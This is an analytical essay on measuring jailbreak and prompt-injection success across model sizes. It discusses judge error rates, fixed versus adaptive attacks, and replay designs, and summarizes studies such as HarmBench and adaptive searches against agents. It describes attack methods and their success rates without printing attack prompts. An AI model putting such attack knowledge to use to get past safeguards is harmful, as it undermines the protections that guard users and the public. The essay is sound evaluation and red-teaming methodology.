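A third possibility is that larger models failed less often but more seriously. If 40% of attacks on a small model are rated 2, 20% of attacks on a large model are rated 4, and the rest are rated 0, both models average 0.8. This could have had only a limited effect on the actual averages, because most ratings were 0 or 4. Anyone can check this by counting how often each rating occurs at each model size in the public file. If the share of 4s and the share of middling ratings are the same at every size, rarer but worse failures can't explain the flat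 average, although responses rated 4 may still differ greatly in severity.

### Which preference model scored the transcripts

Each RLHF model learned from a preference model of its own size, but the paper describes the scorer only as "our harmlessness preference model" and doesn't give its size. Either of the likely scoring setups creates a problem for the size trend.

If the 52B preference model scored everything, it scored the 52B RLHF model that it had helped to train. The smaller RLHF models were trained against other preference models. These were trained on the same human comparisons, so they probably shared some, but not all, of the 52B preference model's errors. The largest RLHF model would then have had an advantage over the smaller ones, which would make the scores rise with size.

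If each size had its own preference model as a scorer, every RLHF model had the same kind of advantage, but a score of 1 from one of the three scorers may not have meant the same as a score of 1 from another. The plain and prompted models' average scores stayed flat across sizes, which is some evidence against a general shift in scale, because such a shift should have moved them too. But the scorers may still have differed only on the kinds of responses RLHF models give.

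All the harmlessness training data came from the 52B prompted model's responses. Responses from small models or RLHF models may look different, so the scorer's error rate may have varied with model size and type even without circularity.

An independent scorer that wasn't used to train the models under test would help. The substitute that Harandizadeh and colleagues trained to imitate Anthropic's published scores isn't independent, because it probably learned the original scorer's errors. People or newer automated judges could rescore the public transcripts without inheriting those errors.

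### How judging errors create a false trend

Two error rates determine how a judge distorts a success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also marks as successes. The expected result is:

expected measured success = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time. On the first system's responses, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, so measured success is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so measured success is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the first system were a large model and the second a small one, a researcher would report that attack success falls by 14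 points with size, even though the true rate is the same for both.

A judge with the same error rates at every model size still changes the apparent trend. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR), or Youden's J. False positives also set a minimum for the measured rate. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 5%, and true success falls from 10% on a small model to 2% on a large one. Measured success falls only from 13.5% to 6.7%, so a fivefold drop looks like a twofold one. Most of the reported successes on the large model would be false positives.

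Judges' error rates can vary between models because of ordinary differences in how the models respond. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which two kinds of automated judge often marked as harmful. They also cite evidence that measured success falls as responses get longer, and suggest that judges may make different errors on long responses. If larger models write longer responses, this difference in errors could by itself look like an effect of model size.

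With a sample of human labels, researchers can estimate the two error rates and reverse the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which comes from epidemiology:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example above, this correction returns 50% for both systems if the analyst uses each system's own error rates. If the analyst pooled equal numbers of labels from the two systems, both would get a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected success rates would then be 38% and 62%, a gap of 23 points, which is worse than the 14-point gap before the correction. The gap grows because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which enlarges any remaining error.

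*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. It compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The task was not red teaming, but the arithmetic is identical. Youden's J for the judge was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
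|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels for each model, refined with the judge's verdicts | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction produced a large, apparently certain difference in the wrong direction. Separate error rates avoided this, but the judge was so poor that the interval was too wide to be useful. The last method, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Its estimate had the right direction but overstated the difference. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, FPR and J for each model, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

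### What the 2026 comparisons of automated judges found

Wan and colleagues show how errors specific to one model can change a comparison. They gave eight automated judges the same responses to an automated attack on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models from Meta of similar size. One of the researchers also labeled all 1,040 responses by a written criterion. These are the success rates according to the human labels and four of the judges:

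| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Keyword matching (counts any response without a refusal phrase) | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier (a model trained to recognize harmful behavior) | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation (a tool that flags harmful text) | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria and a yes-or-no answer | 4.4% | 4.6% |

The human labels show little difference in attack success between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but a researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier might conclude that Llama 3 was more resistant, and one who used only OpenAI Moderation might conclude the opposite. Calculated from Wan and colleagues' counts, the HarmBench classifier's TPR was about 77% on Llama 2 and 38% on Llama 3, largely because it missed Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation's FPR was about 2% on Llama 2 and 7% on Llama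 3. Nearly all its false positives on Llama 3 were refusals, most of them to requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person and some may be wrong, but it is hard to justify counting a refusal as a successful attack.

Keyword matching can be even more misleading when an attack produces strange responses. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translated requests into less widely spoken languages. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. A small model that often misunderstands requests could look unsafe by keyword matching because it doesn't refuse.

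Better judges exist, though their reported accuracy depends heavily on the test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The best, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. JADES's designers also created the first set, which may have favored it, but JADES ranked first on the second set too.

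A judge with high overall accuracy can also make many mistakes about successes. On Mu's second set, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, yet about a third of the responses it marked as successful were failures. The published figures imply that, among 330 responses, it marked about 30 failures as successes and missed about 18 successes. These errors partly cancelled, so the judge would have measured a success rate of about 26%, close to the 22% in the human labels. The same judge's errors might not cancel on another model's responses.

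*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automated judges much less reliable, performing close to chance against its human labels for 6,642 responses from four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The HarmBench classifier, which was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set, was right as little as 45% of the time on an 8B Llama model's responses to undisguised requests and up to 58% of the time on a 27B Gemma model's.

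The sampling explains much of the contrast. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. They considered 1,437 of these responses harmful, and the main accuracy tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The results therefore show how judges handle difficult cases rather than how often they are wrong across a whole study. They also can't show how many harmful responses the initial judge missed.

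*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were slightly less accurate on smaller models' responses. The four models came from three families, so this isn't a clean test of size, but anyone comparing sizes has reason to check for such a difference. Taking a vote among several judges may not solve the problem, because for some kinds of request nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

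### How the definition of success can reverse a trend

Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as success. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They distinguish between requiring that the model did what the request asked (compliance) and requiring that its response could cause harm (consequence).

The definition of success can change how model sizes compare, because larger models may refuse more often but also give more useful answers when they comply. Suppose a small model complies with 40% of harmful requests and a quarter of those answers are usable, while a large model complies with 20% and three quarters are usable. The large model has the lower attack success rate if compliance counts as success (20% versus 40%), but the higher rate if only usable answers count (15% versus 10%).

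Recent studies define a successful attack differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Wan and colleagues varied the requirement with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, steps toward the goal were enough, but fake news had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. Either definition can be reasonable. Reporting separately whether the model complied and whether its response could cause harm shows if a trend across model sizes depends on the definition.

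The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as a success. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only 5s did. Researchers should choose the cutoff before they see results by model size, so that they can't pick the one that gives the clearest trend.

### A procedure for judging a size comparison

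1. Write the success criterion before rating the main data. Wan and colleagues first labeled 520 responses from a separate run, wrote their criterion from that experience and then fixed it. The criterion should cover partial answers, fiction, false information and requests that are not clearly harmful.

2. Draw transcripts at random from every model size, remove the model's name and the attacker's rating, and shuffle them together. Each rater should see all sizes in similar proportions. If raters' standards drift because successes are rare, the drift will then affect every size about equally. Repeating a few transcripts early and late will show how much it happens. Raters may still guess a model's size from its writing, so the blinding is imperfect.

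3. Have at least three people rate each transcript for success, and separately for severity. Requests that need specialist knowledge should go to specialists, whichever model answered them. Researchers should report agreement for each size, because a trend is harder to trust if raters agree much less about one model than another.

4. Use an automated judge for the remaining transcripts, but not one that helped to train or filter any of the models. Check its verdicts against human ratings separately for each size, including transcripts that it marked as failures. Checking only the apparent successes would leave the missed ones uncounted.

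5. Estimate the true rate for each size from its own checks. Suppose the judge marks 10% of the large model's transcripts as successes. Raters check 150 of these and confirm 80%, then check 150 of the rest and find that 2% were successes after all. The estimated true rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%. If the transcripts are independent, the checks add a standard error of about one percentage point, nearly all of it from the transcripts that the judge had marked as failures. More human ratings should therefore go to those. The final confidence interval should also allow for repeated attacks by the same people.

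Outsiders could apply this procedure to the 7,871 RLHF transcripts in Anthropic's public file. If people who had not made the attacks rated even 500 transcripts from each model size, shuffled together, they would provide the evidence about size that the original reviewers could not.

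## Comparing fixed attack sets with adaptive attacks

Some testers send every model size the same list of attacks, and others revise their attacks after each reply. The two groups can find different trends in attack success across model sizes, even if they test the same models and use the same perfect judge, because the judge can score only the attacks they send.

### Why the two can show different size trends

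A fixed attack set measures average success over a list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for whichever attack works best. Average success can fall with model size while the best attack's success rises. In a hypothetical example, each of ten attacks succeeds 40% of the time on a small model. On a large model, nine succeed 5% of the time and the tenth succeeds 60% of the time. Average success falls from 40% to 10.5%, but the success rate of an attacker who finds the best attack rises from 40% to 60%.

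Fixed sets also go out of date, because developers can train newer models to refuse attacks that already circulate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports a likely case. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the success rate of templates shared online for getting around refusals fell from 25.9% to 2.7%, while the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 16.5% to 35.0%. Testing only the templates would have made the newer version look much safer.

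A fixed list of attacks may also work better on the model it was developed against. Mazeika and colleagues took attacks that an automated search had developed against GPT-4 and sent them unchanged to other models. On GPT-4 Turbo, the attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time, 40 percentage points more than a new search aimed at that model. On two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, their success rate was only 8 to 11 points higher than a new search's. The original search was guided by a stronger AI judge, which could explain an advantage on every model, but the much larger advantage on GPT-4 Turbo suggests that the attacks also suited GPT-4 models in particular. Similarly, a list that people developed on a small model can make a larger one look safer than it is.

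Other attacks work only on models that are capable enough to follow them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much computation OpenAI's o1 models spent reasoning before answering. One attack used a prompt containing many arithmetic problems with answers seven times too large, to make the model copy the pattern. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and failed again when the model reasoned for long enough. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security.

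Either method can therefore produce any of the three possible trends:

| Larger models look | With a fixed attack set | With adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | Developers trained the larger models on the listed attacks, or the list's authors wrote it against a small model | Attackers run out of tries or give up sooner on larger models |
| No different | Nearly every attack fails, or nearly every attack works, at all sizes | Attackers eventually find something that works at every size |
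| More vulnerable | Small models can't follow the listed attacks | Attackers find weaknesses that depend on abilities only larger models have, or try harder against larger models |

### Static prompts and live attackers in 2022

This problem arose with the prompted models in Anthropic's 2022 study. Anthropic had earlier tested the fourteen-conversation prompt on RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed collection of sentence openings that a model continues. The prompt reduced toxic language in those tests, especially in the 52B model. Anthropic's earlier work had also generally found that larger models produced more toxic text.

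Neither pattern appeared when people attacked the models live, and at 52B the plain model scored slightly better on harmlessness than the prompted one. A researcher with only the static results would have concluded that the prompt protects the largest model most, although the live results showed no protection at any size.

Part of the reason may be that the static prompts were less adversarial, as Ganguli and colleagues suggest, but the tests also measured different things. Toxicity tests measure offensive language, but red-teamers could succeed by getting harmful advice in polite language. The prompt's sample conversations included no refusals, so the models may have learned from it to be polite but not to refuse harmful requests.

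### HarmBench found no trend within model families

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published the best-known challenge to the size trend that Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. They compared 18 automated or pre-written attack methods on 33 models. Across six families of open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and resistance, and contrasted this with the earlier result.

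Their full results also show how the choice of attack affects the trend. Llama 2 and Qwen are the two families with a model of about 70 billion parameters. These are the success rates for HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which leave out copyright requests and requests that come with background material:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
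| Plain requests (fixed) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Shared templates (fixed) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| AI attacker that rewrites one prompt after each reply (adaptive) | 7.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 58.0% | 51.5% | 54.5% |
| AI attacker that searches many versions at once (adaptive) | 5.5% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 69.5% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

On the Qwen models, the success rate of the shared templates rose with model size, by 14 percentage points from the smallest to the largest, while that of the wider adaptive search fell by 10.5 points. With 200 requests, chance could produce a difference of up to about 10 points at these success rates, so the fall under adaptive search is weak evidence of a real decline. The fixed attacks hardly ever worked on Llama 2, so they could not have revealed a difference between sizes.

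Training affected attack success far more than model size did. Vicuna 7B is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on conversations from commercial chatbots. The templates succeeded 47.5% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 0.1% of the time on Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had gone through several rounds of manual red teaming.

HarmBench and the 2022 study differ in ways that limit how well they can be compared. HarmBench's attacks came from programs or pre-written lists, so nobody got tired, gave up or settled for a milder request. Each model in HarmBench gave its single most likely response to each attack, whereas the 2022 workers saw two randomly sampled responses per turn. HarmBench counted any clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack, even if the answer was wrong, to avoid confusing low ability with safety.

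The models in HarmBench also differ from those in the 2022 study. Several HarmBench families had little or no safety training, so a flat trend in those families agrees with the 2022 results for models without RLHF. Llama 2 is more like the RLHF models, and it also showed no trend with size. Even an attack that searched for a separate string of tokens for each request and model succeeded 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of the time at the three sizes. The Llama 2 results conflict with the 2022 harmlessness scores but fit the red-teamers' flat self-ratings.

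Direct requests for copyrighted text are an exception in HarmBench. Their success rate on Qwen rose with model size, from 4% to 10% to 26%. The researchers counted these requests as successful only if the model reproduced the text, and they suggest that smaller models couldn't do so. Across all of HarmBench's text requests, asking directly succeeded 13.0% of the time on Qwen 7B and 18.3% on Qwen 72B, and the copyright requests account for the whole increase.

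### Size, attack computing and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that the 2022 study's three model sizes are too few to establish the shape of a trend. They tested ten Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of their tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. An automated attack added a few tokens to each input and adjusted them until the model's answer changed from correct to wrong.

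Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attack success fell from nearly 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

When Howe and colleagues attacked the safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests, success did fall at every step up in size. They counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, and the smallest model had refused just 56% of the requests it was given. This selection probably favored the smallest model, because it was tested only on the requests that were easiest for it to refuse. The selection is therefore unlikely to have created the trend. The result agrees with the 2022 harmlessness scores but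 conflicts with HarmBench's results for Llama 2. Differences in training may explain the conflict, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how training varied between sizes.

The trend also depended on whether the attacker's effort was measured in steps or in computing. The attacker needed about the same number of steps against Qwen2.5 classifiers of every size, which suggests that size gave no protection by that measure. But each step requires more computing on a larger model, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computing would succeed less often as size increased. Attack success rose smoothly with effort, so the success rate at a single level of effort does not represent how resistant a model is.

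Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, although their training took more compute.

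The protection depended on where the attacker put the added tokens. The models had trained on attacks that put them at the end of the input. When the attacker moved the tokens slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. No model was reliably protected, whatever its size, when the tokens came at the beginning. A fixed attack set that used only one of these positions would therefore show either a clear advantage for larger models or almost none, depending on the position.

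### Static, automated and human attacks on the same targets

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares all three kinds of attack on AI agents, using hidden instructions in material that the agents read. The fixed attack was a single template from a public benchmark. The adaptive attack was an automated search in which one AI model proposed new versions and another scored how close each had come to success, with up to 800 tries per scenario. These are the results without any added defense:

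| Model | Fixed template | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against hidden instructions. Results from the fixed template suggest that this training prevents most attacks, but the search succeeded almost as often on MetaSecAlign as on the original. The training did slow the search, raising the median number of tries it needed from 14 to 37. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty of attacking GPT-5 Mini.

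Fixed attacks can also hide differences between models. With a filter called PIGuard in front of each of the four models, the template succeeded 0% or 1% of the time, but the search succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-5 Mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who used only the template would have reported that the four protected systems were equally safe.

People did better than the search as a group, but not always individually. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of model, defense and task that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The researchers add that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and that the search might improve a lot with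 several independent runs.

The human success rates per submission are even harder to compare. On one task, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% after a filter was added, and the rate rose for five of the six model settings that people attacked. A filter should not raise the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, so either the attacks or the people sending them must have been different for the filtered system. Anyone who used these rates to measure security would conclude that the filter made the models less safe.

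He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones. For each of several defenses on Qwen3-4B, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged across defenses, the success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

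Adaptation may not be the only reason success doubled. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack, success would have been higher even without adaptation. They also chose a new subset for each model, so the smaller gap on the 8B model can't be attributed to its size.

The attack method can also change how far apart models appear without changing their order. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges agreed:

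| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the target | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewording, counting only answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Adaptive search, counting only answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

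Fable 5.1 was the easiest to attack and Fable 5 the hardest under both persuasion and search, but the gaps between models differed greatly between the two methods. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were nearly equal under adaptive search, but persuasion worked two and a half times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8. The order changed between categories of harm, and Opus 4.8 became the easiest to attack overall if only one or two judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded.

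Fable 5 returned no answer to 44% of attempts, which explains some of its advantage under adaptive search. Among the attempts it answered, it was almost as easy to attack as Opus 4.8. Counting only answered attempts can also mislead, because each model answered a different set of attempts, and these sets may not have been equally harmful. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so the size of Fable 5.1's disadvantage is uncertain. The study compares model versions rather than sizes, but a size comparison could have the same problems.

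### OpenAI's campaign measured both trends

Zaremba and colleagues measured adaptive attacks in a human red-teaming campaign, then reused those attacks as a fixed set. Forty experienced red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of reasoning computation. They tried to get responses that broke the company's rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism or self-harm.

The researchers hid the level from the red-teamers, randomized the order of levels, and rotated people between batches so that each level faced a variety of tactics. Red-teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, spread evenly over the categories. Reviewers checked these prompts for diversity and severity. The researchers then sent each prompt to the other four levels, so every level received 80 prompts written against the others.

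| Reasoning level | Average tries per violation | Violations per 100 tries | Success of 80 prompts from other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 11.0 | 9.1 | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 20% |
| 5 (most) | 22.6 | 4.4 | 19% |

Both measures suggest that more reasoning made the model harder to attack, but they show the improvement at different levels. In live attacks, levels 2, 3 and 4 required about the same number of tries, and level 5 required the most. In the replay, attack success fell up to level 3 and then stayed almost the same. A study that used only the replay would have found no benefit from the highest level.

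The differences between neighboring levels may be due to chance. If every try at a level had the same probability of success, the standard error would be about 2.3 tries at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5. For the replayed prompts, the standard error would be roughly 4 to 5 percentage points. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is more convincing than the exact shape of either trend.

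The replayed prompts also differed somewhat between levels. Level 1 received the prompts that had beaten level 5, while level 5 received those that had beaten level 1. If prompts that beat a more resistant level are stronger, as Dziemian and colleagues found for attacks on different models, this difference would exaggerate the fall from 36% to 19%. A breakdown by the level each prompt came from would show whether this happened, but Zaremba and colleagues published only the totals.

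Every prompt in the replay had succeeded once, yet only about a quarter of the replays succeeded. The prompts may have suited the level people wrote them for, or they may have succeeded the first time by luck, because the model's responses vary. Sending each prompt to its original level again would have helped separate these explanations.

In the same study, fixed and adaptive attacks on harmful requests gave opposite impressions of whether reasoning helps models resist. The researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known ways of getting around refusals, and found that resistance rose almost steadily with reasoning. They then let an AI attacker revise its prompts for up to 25 tries, and it succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. They attribute much of this to a change of goal: the attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, so the model could answer without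 breaking its rules, but the automated judge still compared the answer with the original request. An adaptive test can therefore hide a real improvement if the judge counts answers to milder requests as successes.

### A replay table for model sizes

Researchers can use OpenAI's design to compare model sizes by replacing the five reasoning levels with different sizes and replaying every set of attacks on every model, including the one the set came from.

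1. Collect attacks separately against each size. Give people the same goals and the same attack budget at every size, hide which model they are attacking, and randomize the order.
2. Keep every attack, including failures and attempts that people abandoned. Draw equal numbers from each size's attacks for each goal, so that one easy goal or one prolific person doesn't dominate a set.
3. Send every set to every size and collect several new responses to each attack.
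4. Mix the responses together and judge them without showing which model they came from or which set the attack belonged to.
5. Put the success rates in a table with one row for each set of attacks and one column for each model.

Single messages are easy to replay. For longer conversations, researchers could rewrite each attack as one self-contained message, or replay the conversation only up to the point where it stops making sense. Either choice removes some of the skill people used in the live conversation, so the table should accompany the live success rates rather than replace them.

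In this invented example, the researchers have done all of this for three sizes:

| People wrote the attacks against | Success on small model | Success on medium model | Success on large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 24% | 12% |
| Medium model | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| Large model | 44% | 36% | 30% |

The attacks are the same across each row, so differences in success reflect the models' resistance. Success falls from left to right in all three rows, which means the larger models resist all three attack sets better. Reading down a column shows the effect of changing the attacks on a single model. On the large model, success rises from 12% with attacks written for the small model to 30% with attacks written for the large one, so people adapted well to the large model.

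The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the success rates of attacks on each model with its own set: 40%, 32% and 30%. Success falls by only 10 points from the small model to the large one. Under the earlier split between models and attacks, the large model's greater resistance lowers success by 28 points and adaptation raises it by 18 if the small model's attacks are the reference. If the large model's attacks are the reference, resistance lowers success by 14 points and adaptation raises it by 4.

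Three careful teams could report different trends from this table. A team that used the small model's attacks as a fixed set would report a drop of 28 points, one that used the large model's attacks as a fixed set would report a drop of 14, and one that used adaptive attacks would report a drop of 10.

The same diagonal could have a different cause. Suppose attacks written against the small model succeed 40% of the time on every model, those written against the medium model 32%, and those written against the large model 30%. The models are then equally resistant, and the whole 10-point drop comes from people sending weaker attacks to larger models, perhaps because refusals discouraged them. Only the cells off the diagonal distinguish this case from the first one.

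Researchers often keep only successful attacks, which makes the model they were collected on look more vulnerable than it is. Suppose people write 100 attacks, of which 20 work only on the small model, 20 only on the large model, 20 on both and 40 on neither. The models are equally resistant, since 40 attacks work on each. But if the researchers try the attacks on the small model and keep only the 40 that succeed, the success rate of those 40 is 100% on the small model and 50% on the large one.

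Luck makes the bias worse if researchers count the original success instead of collecting a new response. An attack that works 30% of the time on both models enters the set only if it succeeds on the first model. That model's recorded success rate is then 100%, while the other model's is 30%. Collecting new responses removes this error, but the set still excludes attacks that would have worked only on the other model.

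When a dataset keeps only successful attacks, as many contest datasets do, researchers can leave out the diagonal and compare opposite cells. In the example with 100 attacks, half of those that beat the small model also beat the large one, and half of those that beat the large model also beat the small one, so the comparison correctly finds no difference. The comparison is less reliable when one model took many more tries to beat, because the few attacks that succeeded against it may be unusually strong.

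Outsiders can fill in one column of such a table for Anthropic's 2022 study without access to the original models. They could randomly sample the messages that workers sent to the 2.7B, 13B and 52B RLHF models, rewrite them as self-contained requests, and send them all to one open model with little safety training. If the messages written for the 52B model succeeded less often on the open model than the others did, workers had probably sent the 52B model weaker attacks, which may account for some of the improvement in its harmlessness scores. Outsiders would need to report results for opening and later messages separately, because workers wrote each opening message before seeing any reply in that conversation.

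## Using AI attackers of known ability as a check

A replay table keeps the attacks the same for every model. Researchers can also check a human result by having the same language model attack every model, while letting its attacks change.

An AI attacker with fixed weights is as skilled against the last target as against the first. It doesn't get tired, and researchers can give it the same instructions and number of tries for every model size. They can also choose how capable it is, which is hard to do with people. Running a weak attacker and a strong one against the same targets shows whether a size trend depends on the attacker's ability.

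In most tests, AI attackers start each goal afresh, so unlike people, they can't carry over a method that worked on the last one. Their tactics can also be narrow. Before OpenAI built its strongest attacker, it reported that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new attacks that didn't work. Ten thousand attacks from one AI model still come from a single attacker, so they provide little evidence about how other attackers would do. Using attackers from several model families helps.

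### Success depends on the gap in capability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much the attacker's capability matters. They revised the paper in February 2026 under a more cautious title, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The study covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

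More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects ranging from law to physics. They defined the gap between attacker and target as:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit of a score p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches the scale near the top, where each extra point is harder to gain. A rise from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The fitted curve is:

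logit(success) = 1.73 × gap + 0.79

Each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. When attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the curve predicts 69% success.

The paper gives the constant as −0.79, but its results for individual targets support a plus sign. Only one of the 23 targets behind the curve has a constant of its own below −0.79, so that value can't be typical of them. The sign makes a large difference to what the curve predicts for people. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, which gives these predictions:

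| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted human success (+0.79) | With the printed sign (−0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.77 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 83% | 49% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 37% | 11% |

With either sign, people succeed less as targets improve. Their success rate drops below half at a target score of about 0.93 with the plus sign and about 0.85 with the minus sign.

Four early Llama models did not fit the pattern and are not among the 23. In their individual fits, an attacker of equal capability succeeds only 2% to 14% of the time. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

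The result for any one pair is noisy. With 50 requests and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points even if the requests are independent. The evidence for the curve comes from the pattern across hundreds of pairs.

### A stronger attacker can make a size trend disappear

The Qwen2.5 models, an open family that ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, show what this means for size comparisons. These success rates come from the fits for the smallest and largest models:

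| Attacker | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 72B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, a weak attacker | 84% | 27% | −57 points |
| The strongest attacker in the study | 97% | 94% | −3 points |

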